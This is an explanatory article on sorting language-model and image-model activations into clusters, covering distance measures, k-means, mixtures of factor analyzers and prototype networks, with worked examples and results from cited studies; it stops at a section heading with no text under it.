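# Clustering neural activations into discrete concepts, and how consistent the assignments are

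## What it means to sort activations into concepts

Clustering neural activations is a way to study what happens inside a neural network. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records its activations (the numbers it computes partway through), and sorts them into groups of similar activations. Researchers hope each group matches a concept, which is something the network distinguishes, such as a subject matter or one sense of an ambiguous word. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, and most of its techniques come from older statistical work on grouping data.

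### Activations as points

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token. That vector is the token's activation at that layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each vector, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025).

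A word has a separate activation at each layer for each occurrence, because the layers blend in information from the context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) gives the example of the input "October was cold". The vector for "October" changes from layer to layer, and every other occurrence of "October" in a collection of text has its own vector.

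Treating the 2,304 numbers as coordinates makes each activation a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. This activation space contains every vector the layer could hold, including those that no sentence produces. Activations with similar meanings are often close together in it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives a simple example in which the points for "country", "town" and "city" might be close together, while those for "income", "payment" and "costs" form another group some distance away.

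*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches to interpreting a network. A researcher can start from a list of human concepts and search the network for each, or can break the network's workings into parts first and then ask what the parts do. A network may not use any of the concepts on such a list, and it may use others that nobody would think to include. For example, some image models identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Clustering takes the second approach. It aims to find recurring structure "without specifying in advance what to look for" (Rumbelow, 2026, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

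*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration using BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word, recorded the word's activation in each, and plotted the activations in two dimensions. For "die", the plot showed three well-separated clusters, each with a different meaning, and within one cluster the points ran roughly in order of how many people had died. A numerical test gave a more modest result. The researchers averaged the activations for each word sense in hand-labelled text, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 out of 100 at telling senses apart, compared with 64.8 for always guessing the most common sense.

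### Distance, angle and the common offset

Sorting activations by similarity requires a way to measure it, and two measures are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, found by squaring the difference at each coordinate, adding the squares and taking the square root. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is found by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate, adding the products and dividing by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

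Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give the same vector different nearest neighbours. Suppose A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, 3). A is 1.41 from C and 5 from B, so C is nearest to A by Euclidean distance. But B is nearest by cosine, because A and B point in the same direction and have a cosine of 1, while A and C have a cosine of 0.96. If every vector is rescaled to length one, both measures give the same neighbours, because the squared distance between two such vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine.

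Cosine similarity tends to distinguish raw activations poorly, because they tend to sit in a compact cloud far from the origin and so lie in nearly the same direction from it. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare them to the stars of a distant galaxy, which may be far apart and still occupy almost the same spot in the sky. For example, the points (11, 10), (9, 10), (10, 11) and (10, 9) surround their average, (10, 10), on four sides, yet every pair has a cosine similarity above 0.99.

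Real models behave like this. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the activations of randomly chosen words in GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Newer models show the same problem. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosine similarities above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. For Gemma-2-2B, Adler and colleagues averaged the activations of each of the 1,000 most common tokens. At layer 12, the centre of these averages lay 96.2 units from the origin, and a typical average lay only 64.7 units from the centre.

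The usual remedy is to centre the activations by computing the mean μ of a large sample and subtracting it from each one. The four points above become (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosines between them drop to 0 or −1. Their Euclidean distances stay the same, so centring changes only the angles. Rumbelow centres and then rescales, replacing each activation a with (a − μ)/‖a − μ‖, where the bars stand for length. This discards the activation's distance from the mean, on the working assumption, common in the field, that direction carries the meaning.

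Centring also makes the average cosine over all pairs uninformative, though the cosine between two particular activations is still informative. Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from Pythia-160m, a small research model, and found that the average cosine between the groups' centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 once they centred the data. They take the second figure to be consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions, but it is also consistent with almost any other arrangement. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that K vectors of equal length, centred on their own mean, have an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. The average is −1/3 for the four points and practically zero for a large K. Unequal lengths and unequal group sizes make the rule approximate, but the average still can't show that the centres are evenly spread.

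### Clusters, regions and prototypes

A cluster is a set of activations that a procedure has grouped together. A region is the set of all points in activation space that the procedure would assign to the same cluster, including points that no input has produced yet. Each activation from new text therefore falls in some region, even though it was never in any cluster. A partition is a division in which everything belongs to exactly one group.

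Most procedures represent each cluster by a prototype, a point that stands for it. One kind of prototype is the centroid, the average of the cluster's members, which need not be an activation the network ever produced. For example, the centroid of the four points above is (10, 10), and none of the four is there. Another kind is the exemplar, an activation that the researcher observed. The simplest rule assigns every activation to the nearest prototype, and the resulting regions are called Voronoi cells. Without prototypes or some similar device, closeness does not produce a partition, because A can be close to B and B close to C while A and C are far apart.

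Sending each activation to one cluster only is hard assignment. Rumbelow's method works this way. Soft assignment gives an activation a degree of membership in several clusters. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points and calculate the probability that a given activation x came from each cloud. They call this probability the cloud's responsibility for x:

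R_k(x) = π_k p(x | k) / Σ_j π_j p(x | j)

Here π_k is the share of all activations that belong to cloud k, and p(x | k) is the density of that cloud at x. Suppose two equally common round clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1, are centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The responsibilities are 0.98 and 0.02 for an activation at (1, 0), and 0.60 and 0.40 for one at (1.9, 0). Hard assignment puts both activations in the first cluster and doesn't record that the second activation was almost evenly split between the two.

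### Three claims about one cluster

A concept is what the activations in a cluster are said to have in common, which can mean several things. If someone labels a cluster "settlements", they could mean that its activations lie near each other, that the network treats them alike, or that they share something a person would recognise. Writers on the subject easily shift from one claim to another, though each needs its own evidence.

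Nearness is a matter of geometry. Anyone with the same activations, the same centre and the same distance measure can check it.

Whether the network treats the members of a cluster alike depends on what its later layers do with them. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took two prompts, recorded the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer, then ran the model on the first prompt with A replaced by a blend, A + α(B − A). They tracked how far the model's final vector moved as α went from 0 to 1. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", the output of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, barely moved, then jumped, then barely moved again. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed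 at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions, inside which small changes hardly affect the output, with sharp boundaries between them. The boundaries were absent in untrained networks and grew sharper with training and with model size.

This is strong evidence that sorting activations into discrete groups suits the way networks work. However, Janiak et al. saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. This exception is awkward because Rumbelow and Shafran et al. both cluster activations from Gemma-2-2B, among other models.

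Later layers can respond identically to two distant activations and differently to two close ones. If they read only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, for example, then (0, 0) and (0, 9) are interchangeable, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) are not. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that such mismatches are normal. In one of their examples, ten neurons jointly approximate the function x², and the next step of the network reads a single direction out of the ten dimensions. A method that sees only the activations cannot tell which direction that is, and will describe the other nine as well. In another example, the inputs fall along a complicated curve, which shows up in the activations even though the network doesn't use it. Chughtai and Bushnaq call such patterns features of the activations, as opposed to features of the model.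 Because their examples are constructed, they show that these mismatches can occur, but not how large they are in practice.

The third claim involves a human reader, and it can also fail independently. *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) describes regions of BERT's activation space that match distinct word senses, and also "voids" that match no intelligible sense. Robbani's *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports the opposite case, a pattern that people recognise but the network hardly uses. Robbani took 169 demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus, and compared the distances between them inside the model Mistral-7B with the differences between their real answers to Pew surveys. The two correlated at up to 0.63 at the best locations in the model, but replacing the whole identity in the prompt with another changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Robbani did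 not form clusters, but a cluster label relies on the same kind of resemblance, so it is open to the same doubt.

Williams points out that correspondences between a system's inner structure and the outside world are easy to find, because almost any structure corresponds to something. On the philosophical accounts Williams discusses, a correspondence counts as representation only if the system uses it in a way that explains its success at some task. By that standard, a group of nearby activations does not represent a concept just because a label fits it well.

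### A rival description and three open questions

Most current work describes each activation as a sum of a few directions rather than sorting activations into groups. Each direction stands for one feature, and its coefficient measures how strongly that feature is present. Sharkey and colleagues attribute this approach to two hypotheses, that networks represent concepts as directions and that they represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which can work if only a few are active at once. The standard tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder reconstructs h as approximately b + Dz, where the columns of D are the learned directions and b is a fixed offset. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability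 in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form of training, which minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on nonzero coefficients. Because several coefficients can be nonzero, an SAE can represent an activation as containing two features at once, whereas a hard clustering only assigns it to one group. Rumbelow notes that even an activation near two prototypes is not the sum of the two.

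Anyone who sorts activations into groups, rather than describing each one as a sum, has to explain three things. The first is how the groups are formed, since closeness between activations doesn't determine them on its own. The second is whether an activation would land in the same group on a second run, with the data in a different order or a different random start. The third is whether the groups reflect distinctions the network uses, or make sense to a person reading the labels.

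## Clusters built around averages: k-means, merging and mixtures

Sorting activations into clusters requires more than a measure of closeness, and the most common addition is a set of averages called centroids, one per cluster. Each activation joins the cluster whose centroid is nearest. This rule is circular because the centroids and the cluster assignments depend on each other.

### K-means

K-means gets round the circularity by starting from a guess and correcting it. The researcher chooses k, the number of clusters, and the algorithm looks for the k centroids that make the total squared distance between activations and their centroids as small as possible:

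J = Σ_i ‖x_i − μ_c(i)‖²

Here x_i is an activation, c(i) is its cluster and μ_c(i) is the centroid of that cluster. The algorithm alternates between assigning each activation to the nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the average of its members. Neither step can increase J, because the first minimizes each activation's distance to its centroid, and the average of a set is the point with the least total squared distance to its members. A finite sample has finitely many partitions, so the process eventually stops.

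With k = 2 and starting centroids at 0 and 1, k-means clusters the one-dimensional activations 0, 1, 2, 8 and 10 in two passes. The first assignment leaves 0 on its own and groups the other four, giving a total squared distance of J = 131. Averaging moves the second centroid to 5.25 and lowers J to 58.75. The activations 1 and 2 are then nearer to the first centroid, so they switch clusters, which lowers J to 35.1. Averaging again moves the centroids to 1 and 9 and lowers J to 4. A third pass changes nothing.

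K-means can stop at a clustering that isn't the best one. Suppose four activations lie at (0, 0), (0, 2), (6, 0) and (6, 2), the corners of a wide rectangle. The best two clusters are the left pair and the right pair, with J = 4. But if the starting centroids are the two left corners, each right corner joins the cluster of the left corner at the same height. The centroids then move to (3, 0) and (3, 2) and stay there, with J = 36. Two of the six possible pairs of starting corners lead to this result.

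The usual remedy is to run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J. Arthur and Vassilvitskii's k-means++ (2007) improves the starts themselves. It picks the first centroid at random from the activations, then picks each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If the first pick is (0, 0), the other corners have squared distances of 4, 36 and 40, so the chance of a bad start falls from 33% to 4/80, or 5%. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the expected J is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the best possible. For 64 clusters that factor is about 49, which is a weak guarantee. With thousands of clusters, some part of the space will almost certainly get a bad start in every run, so even the best run will be imperfect.

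Minimizing J can't determine how many clusters to use, because the minimum keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero once every activation has its own cluster. A common rule of thumb is to plot the error against k and look for an elbow, a point after which extra clusters help much less. Shafran and colleagues ran k-means on language model activations as a baseline for their own method, and their results show no elbow. At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean squared error on new text was 1.530 with 1,000 clusters, 1.265 with 8,000 and 1.104 with 32,000. Over both intervals, the error fell by an average of 6 or 7% per doubling of k. At the deeper layers of Gemma and of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, it fell by about 5% per doubling, again without slowing down.

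If the activations formed a certain number of tight groups within that range, the error should drop quickly up to that number and slowly after it. Three values of k are too few to rule out a small elbow between them, but on this evidence k sets how finely the clusters divide the activations, and the data don't favor a particular value. Researchers mostly choose k by convention or by what their hardware can handle.

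### Merging and density

Agglomerative clustering avoids fixing k in advance. It starts with every activation in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The record of merges forms a tree, and cutting the tree at any height gives a partition. The method needs a definition of the distance between two clusters, called the linkage, and three are common:

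- Single linkage uses the distance between the closest two members, one from each cluster.
- Complete linkage uses the distance between the farthest two.
- Ward linkage uses the amount by which the merger would increase J. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B members, this is n_A n_B/(n_A + n_B) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

The choice of rule affects the result even with four activations, such as 0, 2, 5 and 9. All three rules first merge 0 with 2. Under single linkage, 5 then joins {0, 2}, because it is 3 away from that cluster and 4 away from 9. Under complete linkage, the distance from 5 to {0, 2} is 5, so 5 merges with 9. Ward linkage also merges 5 with 9, because that adds 8 to J, while merging 5 with {0, 2} would add 10.7. Single linkage can also join distant activations through a chain of intermediate ones.

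Ward linkage has the same objective as k-means but never undoes a merger. It also takes far more computation on large samples. A million activations have about 500 billion pairwise distances, whereas k-means with 1,000 centroids needs a billion per pass.

Density-based clustering doesn't use averages. In DBSCAN, the classic version, the researcher sets a radius and a minimum count. An activation with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another share a cluster, and their other neighbours join it. The remaining activations are treated as noise. HDBSCAN has no fixed radius. It builds a tree of the clusters that appear as the radius changes and keeps the ones that persist longest. Clusters can have any shape and differ in density, and, unlike in k-means, an activation that fits no cluster can stay unassigned.

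Density is hard to estimate in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because a sample leaves nearly all of the space empty. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, nevertheless ran HDBSCAN directly on the layers of image classifiers. They first divided each unit's values by its largest absolute value, so that units with a wide range wouldn't dominate the distances. The method found few patterns when they kept every unit's value at every image position, but more when they replaced each unit's grid of values with a summary such as the mean.

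Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, judged density clustering infeasible in the full 768 dimensions of their vision transformers. They compressed the activations to at most 50 dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together, and ran HDBSCAN on the result. They used HDBSCAN's tree to compute each activation's degree of membership in every cluster, so their assignments are soft. They acknowledge that UMAP doesn't fully preserve density. HDBSCAN relies on density to find clusters, so some of its clusters may come from the compression.

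### How researchers have used clustering on activations

Clustering neural activations is older than modern language models. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in very short sentences, averaged its internal vectors for each word and merged the averages into a tree. Nouns and verbs formed separate branches, and the nouns split further into animate and inanimate, although the network had seen only word sequences.

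*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which applies clustering to image classifiers. ACE cuts pictures of one class, such as zebras, into segments of several sizes and enlarges each segment to fill the network's input. It then records the segments' activations, groups them with k-means and discards the outliers. A separate test estimates how much each group matters to the network's decision. ACE can't find concepts that don't fit inside a segment.

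For text, *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) applied agglomerative clustering with Ward linkage to the activations of words in BERT. Human annotators then labelled the clusters. Some matched standard linguistic categories, but others, such as kinds of animal and demographic groups, did not. Lower layers tended to group words by form and higher layers by meaning.

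Recent work tends to split clusters rather than merge them. Bisecting k-means starts with all the activations in one cluster, splits it using k = 2, then keeps choosing a cluster to split until it reaches the desired number. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) used it in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* on vision models such as ResNet50, an image classifier. From each of 50,000 images they took one activation per layer, the vector at a single position in the image. They favoured positions that contributed more to the network's output, so that sky and grass wouldn't dominate the sample. They set the number of centroids to eight times the number of channels (the length of each vector).

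The number of centroids is large for the sample. The last blocks of ResNet50 have 2,048 channels, which means 16,384 centroids for 50,000 activations, or about three activations per centroid. A centroid of three activations is closer to an example than to an average. The first blocks, with 256 channels, have about 24 activations per centroid.

Kim and colleagues also don't describe an activation by its nearest centroid, but write it as a weighted sum of centroids, penalising large weights so that most of them are zero. This is much like an SAE's description, except that clustering supplies the vectors being summed. They measured the length of the reconstruction error relative to the length of the activation. In an early block, this was 0.37 for bisecting k-means, 0.60 for classical dictionary learning (an older way to learn such vectors) and 1.90 for an SAE. In the last two blocks they tested,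 the SAE had the lowest error, with 0.51 and 0.48 compared with 0.61 and 0.51 for k-means.

In all six earlier blocks, the SAE's error was between 1.25 and 1.90, whereas replacing every activation with zeros would give an error of exactly 1. Something probably went wrong in training, so these results are weak evidence that k-means reconstructs better than SAEs in general. The comparison with dictionary learning is more convincing.

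Splitting also works on language models. One such tree was built from nearly 25 million activations at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The activations came from 50,000 documents and were centred and rescaled to length one. K-means on a sample of one million produces 64 first-level clusters, and each then splits in two five times, which gives 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048 final clusters. Every activation gets an address, a number from 0 to 63 followed by five binary digits, which can be read at six different resolutions. One first-level cluster of nouns splits into physical and abstract things, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. A cluster of verbs splits less tidily, into two halves that both contain "is", "was", "are" and "be".

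An activation's address in this tree comes from the nearest of the 2,048 final centroids, which may not descend from the nearest first-level centroid. Suppose one first-level centroid is at 0, with children at −3 and 3, and another is at 10, with children at 6 and 14. An activation at 4.8 is nearer to 0 than to 10, but its nearest child is 6, which belongs to the other branch. A split meant only to refine the broad categories can therefore move activations near a boundary from one category to another.

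A more radical variation clusters the differences between activations. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, draw on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who understood concepts as differences. They pair up activations at random, subtract one from the other and run k-means on the results. Each centroid is then a direction that recurs between pairs of inputs. Subtraction cancels the offset that the activations share, so they need no centring. The researchers argue that subtraction is justified if each concept's activations spread equally in all directions, because the direction that best separates two such groups is the difference between their centres.

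Ordinary k-means does badly on these differences. Some of them point in directions where most activations have almost no component and a few have a huge one. Such differences dominate the squared distances and attract many near-identical centroids. Cornet and colleagues measure this with skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution. For N values X_i with mean X̄ and standard deviation σ, it is

skewness = Σ_i (X_i − X̄)³ / (Nσ³)

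They compute the skewness of the dot products of a difference d with all the activations, replace d with −d if the skewness is negative, and give d a weight of 1/skewness. Suppose the products are 10 for one activation in ten and 0 for the rest. The skewness is 2.67 and the weight 0.37. If they are 10 for three activations in ten, the skewness is 0.87 and the weight 1.15, so this difference counts about three times as much. If the products are distributed symmetrically, the skewness is zero and the weight is undefined. The weight applies to the difference rather than the centroid, so it affects only where the averages end up, not which centroid is nearest.

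In DeBERTa, a text model from Microsoft, weighting raised the effective rank of a set of 6,144 centroids from 5.65 to 182. An effective rank of 5.65 means the centroids varied about as much as a set spread evenly over five or six directions. Cornet and colleagues also tested how well the best single centroid predicted each of a set of human labels, such as whether a word names a person or a place. Weighting reduced the typical error from 0.084 to 0.067. Weighted k-means on the activations themselves had a typical error of 0.118, so taking differences also helped. But a method that clusters differences outputs a list of directions, as an SAE does, and no longer assigns each activation to a cluster.

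### Mixtures of factor analyzers

K-means describes an activation by the centroid of its cluster and ignores where in the cluster it lies. It also draws the boundary halfway between two centroids, even if one cluster is long and thin and the other compact. The mixture of factor analyzers, which Ghahramani and Hinton described in 1996, addresses both problems. Shafran and colleagues applied it to language models, apparently for the first time.

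The mixture treats each region k as a cloud with its own mean μ_k and its own main directions of spread. There are r such directions, and they form the columns of a matrix W_k, called the loadings. An activation from region k has the form

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where z is a list of r random numbers from a standard bell curve and ε is separate random noise in each coordinate. The noise variances, which all regions share, form a diagonal matrix Ψ. It follows that the covariance of the region, the matrix that records how far it spreads in each direction, is

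C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

The first term has rank at most r, so the region varies freely in only r directions, and the only variation in the others is separate noise in each coordinate. This keeps the mixture small enough to train. Gemma-2-2B activations have 2,304 coordinates, so a full covariance matrix takes 2.66 million numbers per region, while ten loadings take 23,040.

Adding up the regions gives the density of activations at any point x:

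p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k)

Here π_k is the share of activations in region k, and N(x | μ, C) is the bell-shaped density with mean μ and covariance C. Its height at x depends on (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ), the squared distance from the mean in units of the density's spread. As before, the responsibility of region k for x is its share of the density at x, R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / p(x), which makes the assignment soft.

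Suppose two equally common regions in two dimensions have means (2, 1) and (8, 1) and noise variance 1 in each coordinate. The first has loading (3, 0), so its variance is 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The second has loading (0, 3), so its variance is 1 horizontally and 10 vertically. An activation at (6, 1) is nearer to the second mean, and k-means would assign it there. But dividing each squared distance by the region's horizontal variance gives 16/10 = 1.6 for the first region and 4/1 = 4 for the second. The responsibilities are 0.77 for the first region and 0.23 for the second.

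Once an activation has a region, the mixture splits it into the centroid and a local offset:

x ≈ μ_k + W_k ẑ_k, with ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ_k)

The vector ẑ_k is the best estimate of z given x. For the activation at (6, 1) and the first region, ẑ_k is 1.2, so the offset is (3.6, 0) and the reconstruction is (2, 1) + (3.6, 0) = (5.6, 1). The missing 0.4 counts as noise. If several regions share responsibility for an activation, the full reconstruction is the average of their reconstructions, weighted by R_k(x).

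The mixture can in principle divide an activation among several regions, but Shafran and colleagues note that in practice it assigns each activation almost entirely to one. The number of dimensions probably explains this. If one region fits better than another by just 0.01 per coordinate in the exponent of the density, the difference over 2,304 coordinates adds up to 23, which makes the density under the better region about ten billion (e²³) times higher.

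Responsibilities also add up to 1 for every activation, so an activation far from all the regions still goes to whichever region fits it best, often with a responsibility close to 1. Shafran and colleagues list this as a limitation and point out that the reconstruction error is high in such cases. The density p(x) would also be low, so researchers can check it to find activations that no region describes, which they couldn't identify from the responsibilities alone.

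Rotating the loadings (the columns of W_k) among themselves leaves C_k unchanged, so the data determine the r-dimensional space they span but not the individual loadings. A label given to a single loading therefore partly describes an arbitrary result of training.

### Training and reconstruction

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at each of two layers in two models, twelve mixtures in all. The layers were 6 and 18 in Gemma-2-2B and 8 and 22 in Llama-3.1-8B, about a third and two thirds of the way through each model. Every region had rank 10. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from text in The Pile, a large public collection, using gradient descent on the negative logarithm of p(x). To get the starting means, they ran k-means on four million randomly chosen activations. They set the initial loadings to random numbers, the noise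 variances to 1 and the shares π_k to equal values.

The final positions of the means depend on where they start. Shafran and colleagues compared starting from k-means with starting from random activations and from purely random points. Random points took the longest to train, 38,880 steps against 28,008 for k-means, and often gave poor solutions with the means bunched together (an average distance of 72 between them, against 108). Random activations were the quickest, at 26,136 steps, but fitted the data less well than k-means. The mixture's quality therefore depends partly on k-means, and some of the arbitrariness of k-means may carry over to it.

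The mean squared errors on ten million activations from Wikipedia show how much the local offset adds:

| Model and layer | k-means, 1K | k-means, 32K | Mixture, 1K | Mixture, 32K | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 1.530 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 7.629 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
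| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

In every row, a mixture with 1,000 regions does at least as well as k-means with 32,000 clusters, although it stores only 11,000 vectors (a mean and ten loadings per region). Much of the variation within a cluster must therefore lie along a few directions, and a centroid alone does not capture it.

The comparison with SAEs is mixed. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs had the lower error in all settings, but their figures show exceptions at two of the four layers. At layer 8 of Llama, even plain k-means with 1,000 clusters has less than a third of the SAE's error, which suggests a problem with that SAE.

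### Broad and narrow regions

To find out what the regions contained, Shafran and colleagues sampled regions from every mixture and collected 25 typical contexts for each region. GPT-5-mini then labelled each region as narrow if it followed a specific word or pattern, or broad if it covered a theme. One narrow region in Llama centres on the word "National", and a broad one covers film and television genres.

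The local offsets refine these categories. Shafran and colleagues shifted activations towards a centroid or along a loading and recorded which words the model became more likely to produce. In a narrow Gemma region around "developing", one loading made words about symptoms and diseases more likely, another words about countries, and a third words about drug development. K-means with the same centroid would show only that the word was "developing". In the genre region, one loading corresponded to fantasy and another to detective stories.

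Adding regions made more of them narrow in both models, but the effect was much stronger in Gemma, where the balance shifted towards regions that follow single tokens. In Llama, most regions were still thematic even with 32,000. A broad theme can span several neighbouring regions.

The broad and narrow labels look reliable. On a test set of 29 regions, three human annotators always agreed with one another and with GPT-5-mini. The labels for the loadings, which Shafran and colleagues classed as semantic or syntactic, are much less reliable. The human annotators had an average kappa of 0.29 for these, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The finding that semantic loadings become more common as the number of regions grows depends on those labels, but it is at least plausible, because once a region contains a single word, most of the remaining variation is in how the text uses that word.

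The same method with the same number of regions mostly sorted Gemma's activations by word and Llama's by topic. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this difference may come from the models' architectures, such as how they normalise their activations. Comparing only these two models can't show whether that is the cause, since they also differ in size, vocabulary and training data. But the difference makes it risky to generalise from one model about what a cluster is.

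## Clusters built around examples: prototypes and exemplars

A centroid has no input of its own, so researchers have to interpret it from the activations around it, whereas an exemplar comes with the text or image that produced it. The choice also affects how clusters form, because a centroid moves as its cluster grows and an exemplar stays fixed.

### Averages and real cases

K-medoids, a relative of k-means, represents each cluster by its medoid instead of its average. The medoid is the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. In the cluster 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, the average is 4, which is not a member, and the medoid is 2, with a total distance of 16. K-medoids works with any measure of distance, even one for which an average has no meaning. It takes more computation than k-means, because finding a medoid directly requires the distance between every pair of members, while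 finding an average requires only one pass through them.

Researchers sometimes insert a prototype into a network, or push activations towards it, to see how the output changes. If the prototype is an average unlike any activation the network produces, the change in output may not reflect how the network handles the cluster's members.

An average is also the best summary only for some distance measures. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, point out that it minimises the total distance to the members for Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared Euclidean distance but not cosine distance. Rescaling the activations to length one before averaging mostly removes the problem. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 instead of 1 but points in the direction with the highest total cosine with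 the two.

Averages cause more trouble when activations arrive one at a time. Suppose each new activation joins a cluster if it lies within 2 of the cluster's prototype, and the activations are 0, 1.8, 2.8 and 3.5, in that order. If the prototype is a running average, it moves from 0 to 0.9, then to 1.53 and 2.03, and each new activation is just close enough to join. The first activation is then 2.03 from the prototype, too far to join. If the prototype instead stays at the first activation, 2.8 is too far away and starts a second cluster, which 3.5 joins.

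### Prototype networks

Some networks classify inputs by their distance to prototypes. Snell and colleagues designed one to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples, a task called few-shot classification. The network averages the activations of each class's examples to get a prototype, then assigns a new input to the class with the nearest prototype. With five classes of photographs and five examples of each, it chose the right class 68.2% of the time. Matching networks, an earlier method that compares the input with every example separately, reached 55.3% at best. Part of the gain came from using squared Euclidean distance instead of cosine, which helped both methods.

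Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, wanted prototypes that a person could look at. They let the network learn its prototypes p_j during training and added two penalties, where z_i is the activation of training image i:

R₁ = average over j of min_i ‖p_j − z_i‖²

R₂ = average over i of min_j ‖p_j − z_i‖²

The first penalty keeps every prototype near some training image, and the second keeps every training image near some prototype. With 15 prototypes, the network recognised 99.22% of handwritten digits, compared with 99.24% for a version without the prototype layer. But each prototype was only close to a training image, so the researchers needed a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into images, to see what the prototype looked like.

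*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which drops the decoder and compares parts of images, such as a bird's head, instead of whole images. The network turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. It has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 bird species, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid. For each prototype, the network finds the closest grid vector and converts the squared distance d between them into a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small constant. A weighted sum of the similarities gives the score for each species.

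After the main round of training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest grid vector from a training image of the same species, then retrain the final weights. This lets them display the patch of the photograph each prototype came from. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the replacement can lower the correct species' score by only a limited amount if each prototype moves a short enough distance.

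A prototype can come from a real training image and still not show the object being classified. In *But that's not why*, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) trained ProtoPNet repeatedly and found that between 157 and 251 of its 2,000 prototypes came from patches that didn't overlap the bird in the image. Some of these background prototypes had substantial weight in the network's decisions, but removing them and retraining the final layer lowered average accuracy only from 77.8% to 77.6%. Prototypes also tend to focus on the most distinctive part of the image, according to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), so several may show nearly the same thing.

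Several later prototype networks dropped the replacement step. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, object that those networks' prototypes may match no training patch. They learn a list of vectors from the activations of a network they leave unchanged, and assign each image position to the vector with the highest cosine similarity to its activation. Training minimises the squared distance between each vector and the activations assigned to it, which pulls the vector towards their average. Although the researchers describe the vectors as grounded in the training data, the vectors are therefore closer to centroids than to ProtoPNet's real patches.

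### Reading an ordinary classifier as a prototype model

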